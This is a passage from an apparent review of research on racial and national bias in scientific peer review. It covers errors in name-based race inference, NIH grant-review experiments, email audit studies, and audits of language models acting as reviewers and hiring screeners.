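Perfect labels leave the gap unchanged. If both values are 50%, the labels are worthless and the gap disappears.

Xin and colleagues supply realistic values. They inferred the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their full names and areas of residence, then compared the results with the race the voters had reported. Counting only Black and white voters, 77.4% of those labelled Black were Black and 88.9% of those labelled white were white. If a model scored Black authors' papers 0.5 points lower on a ten-point scale, a study with labels of this quality would find

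0.5 × (0.774 + 0.889 − 1) = 0.33 points

The underestimate would probably be worse for academic authors. About a quarter of these voters were Black. If 5% of a set of authors were Black and the tool made errors at the same rates within each group, white authors labelled Black would outnumber correctly labelled Black authors. PPV would fall to 34% for the Black label and rise to 98% for the white label, and a true gap of 0.5 would be measured as 0.16. More papers would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 0.5.

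Chasalow and colleagues prove that assigning each person to the most likely group shrinks the measured gap even when the probabilities are exactly right.

Errors can also inflate a gap if they are related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for people of their age and gender in the same postal area. By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Errors unrelated to price should have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42. The method was more likely to label Black people correctly in areas where many Black people lived, and premiums also differed between areas, so its errors were related to price.

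A language model that reacts to names would break the assumption in a similar way. If it is given only the name, it can penalise Black authors only when their names suggest that they are Black. If it takes off 0.5 points for such names and half of Black authors have one, Black authors lose 0.25 points on average, while those with such names lose 0.5. A classifier that picks out the same names as the model would give an estimate of 0.5, which correctly measures how the model treats those names but overstates the average loss among Black authors.

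Lockhart and colleagues therefore advise using inferred race to study how others treat people because of their names, and not how people identify.

### Language models as name classifiers

Researchers now also use language models to infer race. Chasalow and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash list typical surnames for each racial group, for use where no census table exists. Their software sorts surnames, including unlisted ones, into clusters of similar names and checks where people with those names live. If the names in a cluster are common only in areas with many Hispanic residents, the people who have them are probably Hispanic.

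The lists' accuracy varied by group. In Florida, 81% of voters with a surname on the Hispanic list were Hispanic, and 71% of those with a surname on the white list were white. The figure was 25% for the Black list and 17% for the Asian list, partly because the Asian list included Lee, a surname most often held by white or Black voters there. The method did nearly as well as BISG for white voters but worse for Black and Asian voters.

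Inferring race from surname lists requires data on where people live and the ethnic make-up of those places, unless the groups share almost no surnames. When Chasalow and colleagues tried to separate Chinese from Japanese residents in the 1900 US census, they removed every surname that appeared on another group's list. Even so, only 19% of the people with a surname on the Chinese list were Chinese. The method is therefore of little use for a worldwide set of authors when a database records only their names and institutions.

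A simpler approach is to give a model a name and ask for the person's race. Dasanaike tested six models in January 2026 on 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each group. The table shows the share of each group that four of the models and BISG labelled correctly:

| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 72.2% | 91.6% | 61.6% |
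| DeepSeek v3.2 | 88.7% | 61.4% | 92.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.6% | 48.9% | 91.4% | 51.2% |
| BISG | 86.8% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 48.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash recognised far more Black voters than BISG did. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the models had the full name and county while BISG had only the surname and county. Without first names, Gemini's overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 78.5% to 69.9%, compared with 68.2% for BISG, so first names account for much of their advantage over BISG. All four models did worse for Black and Asian voters than for white and Hispanic ones, and GPT-4.1-mini missed about half of the Black voters and about half of the Asian voters.

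Outside the United States, the results depended on how distinctive the names were. Gemini correctly identified the religious sect of 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics. It also distinguished members of India's Scheduled Castes from members of its Scheduled Tribes in 129 of 130 cases, but these were all sitting members of parliament, so it may have used information about the individuals rather than inferring their group from their names. The same could happen with well-known researchers.

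Older tools have similar trouble with international authors. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* tested NamSor, a commercial classifier, on researchers around the world and found that it recognised most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names but few Nepalese or Tanzanian ones. It identified an author's continent more accurately than their country or ethnicity.

Researchers who group authors by the reviewing model's own guesses, right or wrong, have to report the result as an effect of apparent race.

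### Labelling people without asking them

Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to infer real people's identities from their names alone. Labelling people without asking them overrides their own account of who they are, and the errors fall mostly on already overlooked groups. Tools that identify members of a persecuted minority can also put them in danger, whatever the designers intended. Lockhart and colleagues add that researchers rarely try to infer sexuality or disability from names, although that information might be useful too. They think it is sometimes right not to use the technology.

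Defenders of inferring race from names argue that many disparities would otherwise go unmeasured. Kozlowski and colleagues call name-based inference imperfect but often necessary. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* acknowledges that self-identification is the most valid measure of identity, but rejects it as unworkable for a very large dataset. Self-identification is also impossible for people in historical records who are dead or cannot be reached. On this view, refusing to estimate race avoids mislabeling authors but may also let a biased system escape scrutiny.

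This reply is strongest for studies that publish only totals and give nobody an individual label, and Kozlowski and colleagues restrict the use of inferred race to the study of groups. It is weakest for Black authors, who are among the people it is meant to help, because the tools tested on academics mislabel most of them. A gap that has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.16 could be mistaken for evidence that a model is fair.

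Asking people their race is also more practical than critics suggest. Lockhart and colleagues collected almost 20,000 answers by email, although the 86% who didn't reply may differ from those who did. Even a smaller survey would let researchers measure how often a tool mislabels the authors they are studying, instead of relying on error rates measured on voters. Xin and colleagues point to another option, in which a trusted third party holds the self-reported data and runs the comparison without revealing anyone's race to the organisation under study.

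## What is known about race and country in human peer review

A model that treats some authors unfairly might still be fairer than human reviewers, so its results need to be compared with theirs. Experiments mostly find that an author's apparent race or country has a small effect on reviewers' judgments, but comparisons of real authors often show much larger gaps in funding, waiting time and citations.

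### Changing the name on a grant proposal

The experiment most like an audit of a reviewing model used grant proposals. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (*Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, 2019) put invented applicants' names on 48 real proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Half of the original proposals had won funding. NIH reviewers see who the applicant is and have to score the applicant as well as the project. The researchers made versions of each proposal with names that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. They took the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists and used only those that more than 90% of people had assigned to the intended race.

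The analysis covered 412 scientists, who reviewed three proposals each, two with white men's names and one with a name from another group. They used NIH's forms and its scale, on which 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor. The table shows how the score differed from that of the same proposals under a white man's name:

| Name suggests | Difference in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | 0.13 worse | 0.13 better to 0.40 worse |
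| Black woman | 0.15 better | 0.44 better to 0.13 worse |
| White woman | 0.11 better | 0.40 better to 0.15 worse |

None of these differences is statistically significant. All three are also significantly smaller than half a point, which Forscher and colleagues had chosen as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Half a point is a quarter of the gap between their stronger and weaker proposals. The researchers repeated the analysis in 4,536 ways, and almost none of the results showed a significant bias in favour of white or male applicants.

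The reviewers knew they were in a study, though not what it was about, and may have tried harder than usual to be fair. They also had fewer proposals to read than real NIH reviewers do. According to Science's *Applicant’s race or gender doesn’t appear to influence NIH peer reviewers*, some scientists objected that the study implied bias doesn't exist. Forscher's team denied claiming this. Their conclusion covers only the first round of scoring, and bias could still enter when a panel discusses the scores or when NIH decides what to fund.

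### Hiding the applicant's identity

NIH has also tested what happens when reviewers don't know who the applicant is. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, had more than 2,000 scientists review 1,200 real applications again. Of these, 400 came from Black scientists and 400 from white scientists whose applications resembled them in earlier scores, career stage, institutional funding and other features. The remaining 400 were a random sample from white scientists. For each application, three reviewers read the original and three others read a version without the applicant's name and institution. The average scores were as follows, with lower scores better:

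| Applicants | Identity shown | Identity removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 worse |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 worse |
| White, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 worse |

Removing identities roughly halved the gap between Black and matched white applicants' scores, from 0.24 points to 0.12, entirely because white applicants' scores got worse. This 0.12-point reduction could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.29. The preregistered main test was therefore not significant, although a secondary test with the random sample was.

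Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. White applicants may benefit from a halo effect, in which a reviewer who recognises a respected name or university rates everything about the project more generously. Or redaction may have made the applications harder to judge. A leading expert in a technique might rely on their name to show that they can use it, and such established applicants are disproportionately white. In that case, the effect of redaction would fade once applicants learned to write for reviewers who don't know who they are.

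The results don't rule out a penalty for Black applicants either. If redaction made every application score 0.16 points worse because information was missing, and hiding race also removed a 0.12-point penalty for Black applicants, their scores would worsen by 0.04 points, as they did. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant was Black gave slightly better scores, other things being equal, which counts against this explanation. But they guessed after scoring, and many probably suspected that the study was about bias.

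Even after redaction, reviewers named the applicant or research group in about 22% of cases. When identities were shown, reviewers identified only 58% of Black applicants as Black, so an average over all Black applicants would understate any reaction to apparent race.

*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) summarises three trials that tested whether institutional prestige or country affects how reviewers rate papers. At the *American Economic Review*, hiding authors' names made no detectable difference to the relative ratings of papers from higher- and lower-ranked universities. In a study of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association between 2000 and 2004, reviewers favoured American abstracts more when they could see the authors' identities. In the third trial, Tomkins and colleagues (2017)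 assigned each of 500 papers at a computer science conference to two reviewers who could see the authors' identities and two who could not.

Reviewers who could see who wrote a paper were more likely to accept it if it came from a top university. The systematic review *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* gives an odds ratio of 1.58 for this effect, compared with 1.01 for papers from the United States. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the figure for American papers is close to that, but its confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 1.55, so the trial could have missed a substantial country effect in either direction.

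### Changing the country on an abstract

Nielsen and colleagues ran a larger experiment to separate the effect of country from that of prestige. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract from their own field. The affiliation listed on the abstract was a high-status American university, a lower-status American university or a lower-status university elsewhere. Comparing the two American versions shows the effect of prestige, and comparing the two lower-status versions shows the effect of country.

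The scientists rated originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total score between 4 and 20. Neither country nor prestige had a detectable effect, and the 99% confidence intervals excluded any difference larger than 0.28 points. The scientists also said whether they would open the full paper and whether they would accept the abstract for a selective conference. Of 36 comparisons within disciplines, two were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. Public health researchers were less inclined to open a paper from outside the United States, and political scientists were less inclined to accept an abstract from a high-status university.

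This is strong evidence against a large country effect on how scientists rate an abstract they have been asked to read carefully. It provides little evidence about whether they would have chosen to read it, and their answers had no consequences.

Harris and colleagues (2017) found that country affected how doctors in England rated research abstracts. As Smith (2017) describes in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, 347 clinicians each rated the same abstracts twice, a month apart. Between the two ratings, the researchers switched the source between a rich country (Harvard or the University of Freiburg) and a poor one (Addis Ababa in Ethiopia or Mzuzu in Malawi). Only three clinicians noticed. On 100-point scales, a rich-country source raised ratings of relevance by 4.5 points and willingness to recommend the abstract to a colleague by 3.05 points. Ratings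 of the strength of the evidence were about the same either way. Smith puts the differences at around 25%, but the estimates in points are much smaller.

Harvard and Mzuzu differ in fame as well as in country, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The questions that showed an effect are also the ones on which location might reasonably matter. A doctor in England could assume that a team in Malawi had studied patients and hospitals unlike the doctor's own. Kukull, a grant reviewer interviewed by Reuters for *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations*, saw the result as a possible sign of trust rather than prejudice, and suggested that showing readers full papers might have reduced the effect. An earlier experiment by Harris's team, with 899 American public health professors, was less conclusive, because only one of its four abstracts was more likely to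 be recommended when it came from a rich country.

### Who gets a reply

Scientists also judge one another when they decide whether to share a paper or dataset with a stranger who asks for it. Such requests make good field experiments because recipients don't know they are being studied. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2026) posed as invented PhD students and emailed researchers to ask for copies of 18,000 of their articles. The German student got replies to 14.8% of requests, the Nigerian student to 11.4% and the Pakistani student to 10.8%. All three claimed to attend American universities, and the rank of the university made no significant difference.

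In January and February 2026 the team sent another 16,000 emails, this time asking for data that the authors had promised to share on request. The student was English or South African and attended a higher- or lower-ranked university in either country. The researchers varied these attributes independently:

| Attribute | Reply rates | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student: English or Black South African | 14.7% and 12.1% | 2.6 |
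| University's country: England or South Africa | 14.4% and 12.5% | 1.9 |
| University's rank: higher or lower | 14.5% and 12.4% | 2.1 |

All three differences are significant, so the country of the institution had an effect here that its rank and the student's identity can't explain. However, the experiment included only two universities from each country, and recipients may have known things about Exeter or Cape Town besides their rankings.

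The evidence about race is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues used only one name for each identity, such as Karl Wagner or Kabelo Molefe, and their emails stated the student's home country. Recipients could therefore have reacted to nationality instead of race, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

*Audit experiment exposes challenges and possible bias in scientific data sharing* reports an earlier experiment, in 2022, that dealt better with this problem. The researchers asked 1,634 authors for data in the name of a student, and varied whether the name was Chinese or Anglo-Saxon separately from whether the student lived in China or the United States. They also varied the student's gender and the university's prestige. Requests under Chinese names had a response rate 7 percentage points lower, while prestige and gender made no difference to the response rate. An exploratory analysis found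 the disadvantage only for male Chinese names. The researchers suggest that suspicion of Chinese espionage and hostility during the pandemic may have contributed. If so, the size of the effect may differ in other years.

In these experiments, most of the bias was in whether people replied at all. Once someone replied to one of Ibrahim's students, the chance of getting the article or data was about the same for every identity. People can ignore an email quickly and without justification, whereas Forscher's reviewers had to read a whole proposal and write a critique. That could explain why the email recipients showed bias and the reviewers did not. Another possible reason is that Forscher's Black applicants were Americans with American training, while most of the students who faced bias in the email experiments presented themselves as foreign.

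### Gaps between real authors

Ginther and colleagues (2011) found the best-known racial gap in research funding, at the NIH. Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were 55% as likely as white scientists to win an award. Nakamura and colleagues report that the gap has persisted. The gaps for Hispanic and Asian scientists are smaller. Their award rates were 81% and 83% of the white rate in 2013, and both had reached 88% by 2020.

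Part of the funding gap depends on what people study. Black scientists more often propose topics with low success rates, and later work traced those low rates mainly to differences between NIH's institutes, which fund from about 10% to nearly 30% of applications. Scores also differ by race. NIH reviewers rate five criteria, such as significance and approach, before giving an overall score. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, found that the criterion scores completely account for the racial gap in overall scores. Reviewers therefore don't seem to add a further penalty when they combine their judgements, but this doesn't show whether the criterion scores themselves are fair.

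Journals also show gaps. Liu, Rahwan and AlShebli (2023), in *Non-White scientists appear on fewer editorial boards, spend more time under review*, measured how long a million papers took to go from submission to acceptance. They compared each paper with others in the same journal and year:

relative delay = (days for this paper − average days) / average days

Relative delay is how much longer than average a paper took, so a paper that took 110 days where the average was 100 has a relative delay of 10%. Of the 20 countries with the longest relative delays, 19 were in Asia, Africa or South America. Among papers written entirely in the United States, those with mostly Black authors had the longest delays. American papers by Black and Hispanic authors were also cited less than their textual similarity to other papers would predict.

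The time to acceptance includes the time authors spend revising, which may be longer for a team with fewer staff or less practice writing in English, so reviewers aren't necessarily responsible for a delay. Liu and colleagues also had no data on rejected papers, and they inferred race from names, which introduces labelling errors.

A newer analysis covers submissions, including those that were rejected. Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* (2026) reports that the analysis found that scholars who work in China or have Chinese-sounding names struggle to get papers accepted by elite journals. Submissions still differ in topic, quality and language, so this gap alone doesn't prove bias.

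Ratings of papers already in print show almost no regional gap. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings on H1 Connect, a website where experts recommend biomedical papers. On a scale from 1 to 3, judges rated papers from their own country 0.06 points higher than others, and papers from their own region (Global North or Global South) 0.05 points higher. Differences in judges' strictness explained 26% of the variation in ratings, while affiliation explained less than 1%.

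The small differences in points are better evidence of fairness than the small share of variation. If a fraction p of authors belong to a group and reviewers mark them down by d standard deviations, the group explains roughly p(1 − p)d² of the variation. In 2020 about 2.3% of NIH applicants were Black. A penalty of half a standard deviation for a group of that size would be severe, yet it would explain only

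0.023 × 0.977 × 0.5² = 0.6%

of the variation in scores. H1 Connect also has a selection problem. Its experts choose which papers to rate, and the lowest rating is "Good", so an expert who overlooked research from poor countries would leave no trace in the data.

### Why the gaps look larger than the experimental effects

Some of the contrast comes from the units. Experiments usually report points on a scale, while funding statistics report success rates, and competition turns small differences in the first into large differences in the second. Taffe (2021), in *Blinding peer review*, puts the number of NIH applications at about 55,000 a year, of which 11,000 win funding, or 20%. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as Nakamura's figures imply, and that the best 20% get the money. The funding line is then 0.84 standard deviations better than the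 average. If a group scores b points worse, its success rate is

1 − Φ(0.84 + b / 1.2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Average score worse by | Success rate | Relative to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.16 points | 17% | 83% |
| 0.37 points | 13% | 63% |
| 0.50 points | 10% | 52% |

Nakamura and colleagues found the 0.37-point difference between Black applicants and the random white sample when identities were shown. It is a small effect by the usual conventions, but it would produce a funding gap close to the 55% that Ginther found. By the same calculation, a half-point penalty would halve an applicant's chances, so half a point is too high a threshold for negligible bias. Forscher's best estimates are close to zero, but the interval for Black men extends to a penalty of 0.40.

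One explanation for the difference in scores is that applications and papers differ before any reviewer sees them. In Nakamura's data, accounting for career stage, institutional funding, gender and whether the application was a renewal or resubmission cut the racial gap from 0.27 points to 0.13. Resources also differ between countries. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 376 researchers and found that 81% of those in the Global North had access to Springer Nature's journals through their institution, compared with 54% in the Global South. Experiments hold such differences constant, so even one that measured bias perfectly should show a smaller effect than the raw gap.

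The other answer is that experiments miss part of the bias. They test one decision at a time, usually with reviewers who know they are being observed, but a career depends on many decisions. If bias cut a scientist's chances by 5% at each of four successive stages, the combined loss would be 19%. Researchers can also miss earlier bias when they adjust for differences between scientists. For example, someone who unfairly lost a first grant has nothing to renew, so researchers who adjust for renewals will treat the resulting gap as explained.

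The first answer has better support for race in NIH's first round of scoring, since changing the applicant's name made little difference and removing it did not help Black applicants. The email experiments make the second harder to dismiss for authors with foreign names or institutions. An editor who decides within minutes whether to send a paper to reviewers is more like someone reading an unexpected email than like Forscher's reviewers, but none of these experiments tested editors.

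## Experiments that change the author's apparent race

A language model can act as either editor or reviewer, so one experiment can test both decisions. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the main test so far of whether a model reviews a paper differently because of the author's apparent race. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, the same ten papers under 40 invented names and compared its verdicts. The results below come from the study's August 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

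### Ten papers, forty names, four universities

All ten papers had appeared in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, in early 2025. Four came from the physical sciences (including mathematics and computer science), three from biology and medicine, and three from the social sciences. The researchers removed the real authors' names and altered the titles and abstracts, because GPT-4o-mini had identified who wrote some of them. They then added a line naming an invented author and a university.

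The names include eight each that suggest a white, Black, Hispanic and Asian American author, plus four Chinese and four Indian names. Half the names in each group are women's. Examples are Katie Burns (white), Darius Mosby (Black) and Priya Kumar (Indian). The researchers chose names by methods that earlier audits had validated, but such names can still suggest social class as well as race. One of the Black names, Jermaine Jackson, is also the name of a well-known singer. Two of the universities are elite American research universities, and two are less prestigious ones nearby.

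As an editor, the model scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review (a desk rejection). As a specialist reviewer, it gave another score from 1 to 100, wrote comments, counted the issues it had raised, and recommended for or against rejection. Each task had its own prompt. The reviewer prompts also included abstracts of recent *PNAS* articles in the same field as examples of what the journal publishes.

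The design is fully crossed, which means that every name appears with every university on every paper. The model repeated each combination 50 times:

40 names × 4 universities × 10 papers × 50 runs = 80,000 responses per task

Versions with no author added 500 responses per task, bringing the total for the five tasks to 402,500. The names Darius Mosby and Katie Burns appear equally often with each university and each paper, so a difference between their results can't come from the university or the text.

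Howell and colleagues estimated all the effects together in a regression. For the scores it has this form:

ln(score) = α + β₁·Named + β₂·LowPrestige + β₃·Female + β₄·Black + β₅·Hispanic + β₆·Asian + field + error

Each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, so β₄ compares Black authors with white authors of the same gender at the same kind of university. Because the regression uses the logarithm of the score, the coefficients are approximate percentage differences. If β₄ is −0.003, Black authors score about 0.3% lower, or 0.2 points on a score of 72. For the decisions, the outcome is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, so β₄ is the difference in the probability of rejection.

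Howell and colleagues merged 16 Asian American, Chinese and Indian names into a single variable for Asian authors because outcomes varied little between them. The merged estimate would not show a penalty for Chinese names if Indian names had an equal advantage. It also can't be compared directly with the email experiment in which Chinese names received fewer replies.

### Race barely moved the scores

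Black authors' scores were 0.2 to 0.3% lower than white authors'. Race had no significant overall effect on how often the model rejected a paper. The simple averages give a sense of scale:

| Author line | Editor's score | Reviewer's score | Reviewer recommends rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name | 82.06 | 72.19 | 6.8% |
| Black name | 81.94 | 72.01 | 7.3% |
| Hispanic name | 82.08 | 72.21 | 6.2% |
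| Asian name | 82.13 | 72.25 | 6.5% |
| Prestigious university | 82.49 | 72.36 | 6.4% |
| Less prestigious university | 81.66 | 72.00 | 6.9% |
| No author shown | 81.38 | 71.77 | 8.2% |

University prestige affected the scores more than race did. Moving the same author to a less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 0.83 points and the reviewer's by 0.36, while using a Black name instead of a white one lowered them by 0.11 and 0.18 points.

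The racial and prestige gaps in rejection rates are both about half a percentage point. The prestige gap is statistically clearer because the researchers could compare the same 40 names at both kinds of university. To measure a racial gap, they had to compare different names, eight in each group, and those names differ in ways other than race.

The rejection results also depend on very few papers. The model never desk-rejected a paper from the physical or social sciences, yet its overall desk-rejection rate was 10%, with almost no variation between authors. This pattern would result if the model rejected one of the three biology papers nearly every time and never rejected the other nine papers. In that case, the rejection rates can't reveal any kind of bias, because each paper's outcome was almost fixed.

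The reviewer's recommendations have a milder form of the same problem. Outside biology, every estimated effect on rejection is close to zero and very precise, which implies that the model hardly ever recommended rejecting those seven papers. Nearly all the rejections must then come from the three biology papers, which the model recommended rejecting in about 22% of reviews. For these papers, a Black name raised the rejection rate by an estimated 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval -0.9 to 3.9). The experiment therefore can't exclude a rise from 22% to 26%, which would matter to an author.

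All ten papers had also passed review at *PNAS*. A name might have more influence on a borderline paper.

### What survived the correction

Howell and colleagues also looked for racial effects within each field and each kind of university. The revision applies Holm's method to the dozens of resulting comparisons, multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The analysis by university prestige had 40 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be an 87% chance of at least one significant result without the correction.

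These are all the estimates for Black authors in the two analyses that were significant before correction:

| Outcome | Where | Difference from white authors | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | Less prestigious universities | −0.3% | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's score | Social sciences | −0.2% | 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| Editor's score | Social sciences | −0.3% | 0.022 | 1.0 |
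| Reviewer's score | Prestigious universities | −0.5% | 0.037 | 1.0 |
| Recommended rejection | Prestigious universities | +1.2 points | 0.027 | 0.91 |

Only the first two survive, and each is a quarter of a point or less on the 100-point scale. No estimate for Hispanic or Asian authors survives.

The 1.2-point rise in rejections for Black authors at prestigious universities is the most troubling result in the study, because it is nearly a fifth of the usual rejection rate there. The 2025 version reported it as a finding, but it is no longer significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Neither is the difference in treatment between Black authors at prestigious and less prestigious universities (p = 0.026 before correction, 0.42 after). Holm's method is strict, so this doesn't prove that the effect is absent. A new experiment that tested only this hypothesis, on different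 papers, would be a much better test.

By contrast, one interaction between gender and prestige remained. Among authors at prestigious universities, women were rejected less often than men, while at other universities they were rejected more often. The two gender gaps differ by 1.6 points.

The revision changed the prestige results as well. In 2025 the researchers had calculated standard errors by grouping responses by both name and university, which is unreliable with only four universities. This method gave the prestige effect on rejection a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. The revision groups responses by name alone. The prestige penalty in editors' scores remains significant in all three fields after correction. But the rise in rejections in biology, which was significant in the first version, now has a p-value of 0.062 even before correction.

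The first version also emphasised that showing the author's identity cut recommended rejections by about a quarter. The averages fall from 8.2% to 6.7%, but the 8.2% figure comes from only 500 responses, and a simple test gives a p-value of 0.22.

### Large gaps in the invented CVs

Howell and colleagues had a model write CVs for these authors to find out what it assumes about them. They generated five CVs for each of the 1,600 combinations of name, university and field, or 8,000 in total. A typical CV describes Darius Mosby as an assistant professor of applied mathematics at Harvard with 13 papers and 1,300 citations.

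Here the racial gaps were large. The model gave white academics an average of 34.1 publications, Black academics 27.1, Hispanic academics 26.7 and Asian academics 23.7. With the other attributes held constant, citations were 24% lower for Black academics than for white academics, and 35% lower for Asian academics. The gap by university prestige was even larger, with 39.3 publications for academics at prestigious universities and 14.8 for those at other universities. The model was also far more likely to give tenure to academics at prestigious universities, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

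The CVs can't be compared directly with the review scores, so they don't show that the reviewing model holds strong racial stereotypes but keeps them out of its scores. A different model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote the CVs, and its prompt stated each person's race and gender, whereas the reviewing model saw only a name. Inventing a career is also a different task from judging a paper.

Still, the CVs allow a rough check of one explanation, that the text of a paper simply outweighs the name. Suppose that a model starts with an opinion of the author and gives it weight w, while the text gets weight 1 − w. A gap of d in its opinion of two authors then produces a gap of w × d in their scores. The prestige results can set the scale. A difference of 24.4 publications between the two kinds of university went with a difference of 0.83 points in the editor's score, or 0.034 points per publication. The racial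 gaps in the CVs should then produce

Black authors: 6.9 × 0.034 = 0.24 points lower than white authors

Asian authors: 10.4 × 0.034 = 0.35 points lower than white authors

The actual scores were 0.11 points lower for Black authors and 0.08 points higher for Asian authors. If the text diluted the effect of the CVs, that could explain why the penalty for Black authors was small, but not why Asian authors, who had the weakest CVs, received no penalty.

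One reason may be that publication counts mostly reflect seniority. In the invented CVs, tenured academics averaged 64 publications and untenured ones 14, and Asian academics had a third of white academics' odds of tenure. A model could treat an Asian author as likely to be young without rating their paper lower. The gaps also depended on how the researchers prompted the model. When it directly estimated the average impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) of the journals each person published in, the figure was 3.72 for white academics and 3.44 for Black academics. When it invented the publications one by one and the researchers calculated the average, the figures were 5.39 and 5.33, and Asian academics had the highest at 5.52.

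Another explanation is that training suppresses bias where it would be visible. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to give answers they consider acceptable, a stage called post-training. Scoring a named person resembles the situations in which developers look for discrimination, but inventing a CV does not. The best test would compare a model's paper scores before and after post-training. Howell and colleagues tested only finished models, so the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from studies of hiring.

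### The same kind of test on job applicants

Researchers have audited language models as recruiters far more often than as reviewers. The results vary in direction as well as size.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Compared with otherwise similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women's chances of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 percentage points lower.

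When An and colleagues compared all Black applicants with all white ones, the gap was only 0.07 points, because the advantage for Black women offset much of the penalty for Black men. Howell and colleagues' racial estimates also combine men and women, so they could hide a similar pattern. An's team later extended the hiring study to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men.

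*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found a different result using real applications from 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district, including transcripts of their interviews. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, and women moderately higher than men. When asked to state each candidate's race and gender, the models gave the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases, so the applications had conveyed it.

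The largest comparison across models is more recent. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview. They took the names from the lists behind the Boston and Chicago experiment and the later audit of 108 large firms. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is

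(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

in favour of white names, close to what Kline and colleagues found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and most significantly favoured Black ones:

| Model | Released | Gap in interview rate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names | Yes |
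| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 0.16 points in favour of Black names | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 points in favour of Black names | No |

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the bias in the training data and then, as the methods improved, brought models closer to neutral. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, likewise suspect that efforts to correct bias caused the preference for minority candidates. Neither team tested its explanation directly, and Gao's panel has only one model from before 2024. The famous names may also contribute, because newer models may recognise them from earlier tests for discrimination.

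GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names in Gao's hiring experiment but gave slightly lower scores to Black authors in Howell's paper-reviewing experiment. The names and prompts differed, and both effects are small, but a model's bias in hiring doesn't reliably predict even the direction of its bias in peer review.

Other comparisons support the same caution. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in An's experiment, but GPT-3.5-turbo was 1.9 points more willing to interview men in Gao's. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, such as how to negotiate the purchase of a car. Names associated with Black women led to the least favourable advice, although Black women had received the highest scores in An's experiment. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, an audit of systems that use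 language models to retrieve résumés, found the opposite extreme to Gao's newer models, with White names at an advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Those percentages measure how often a gap appeared, not how large it was.

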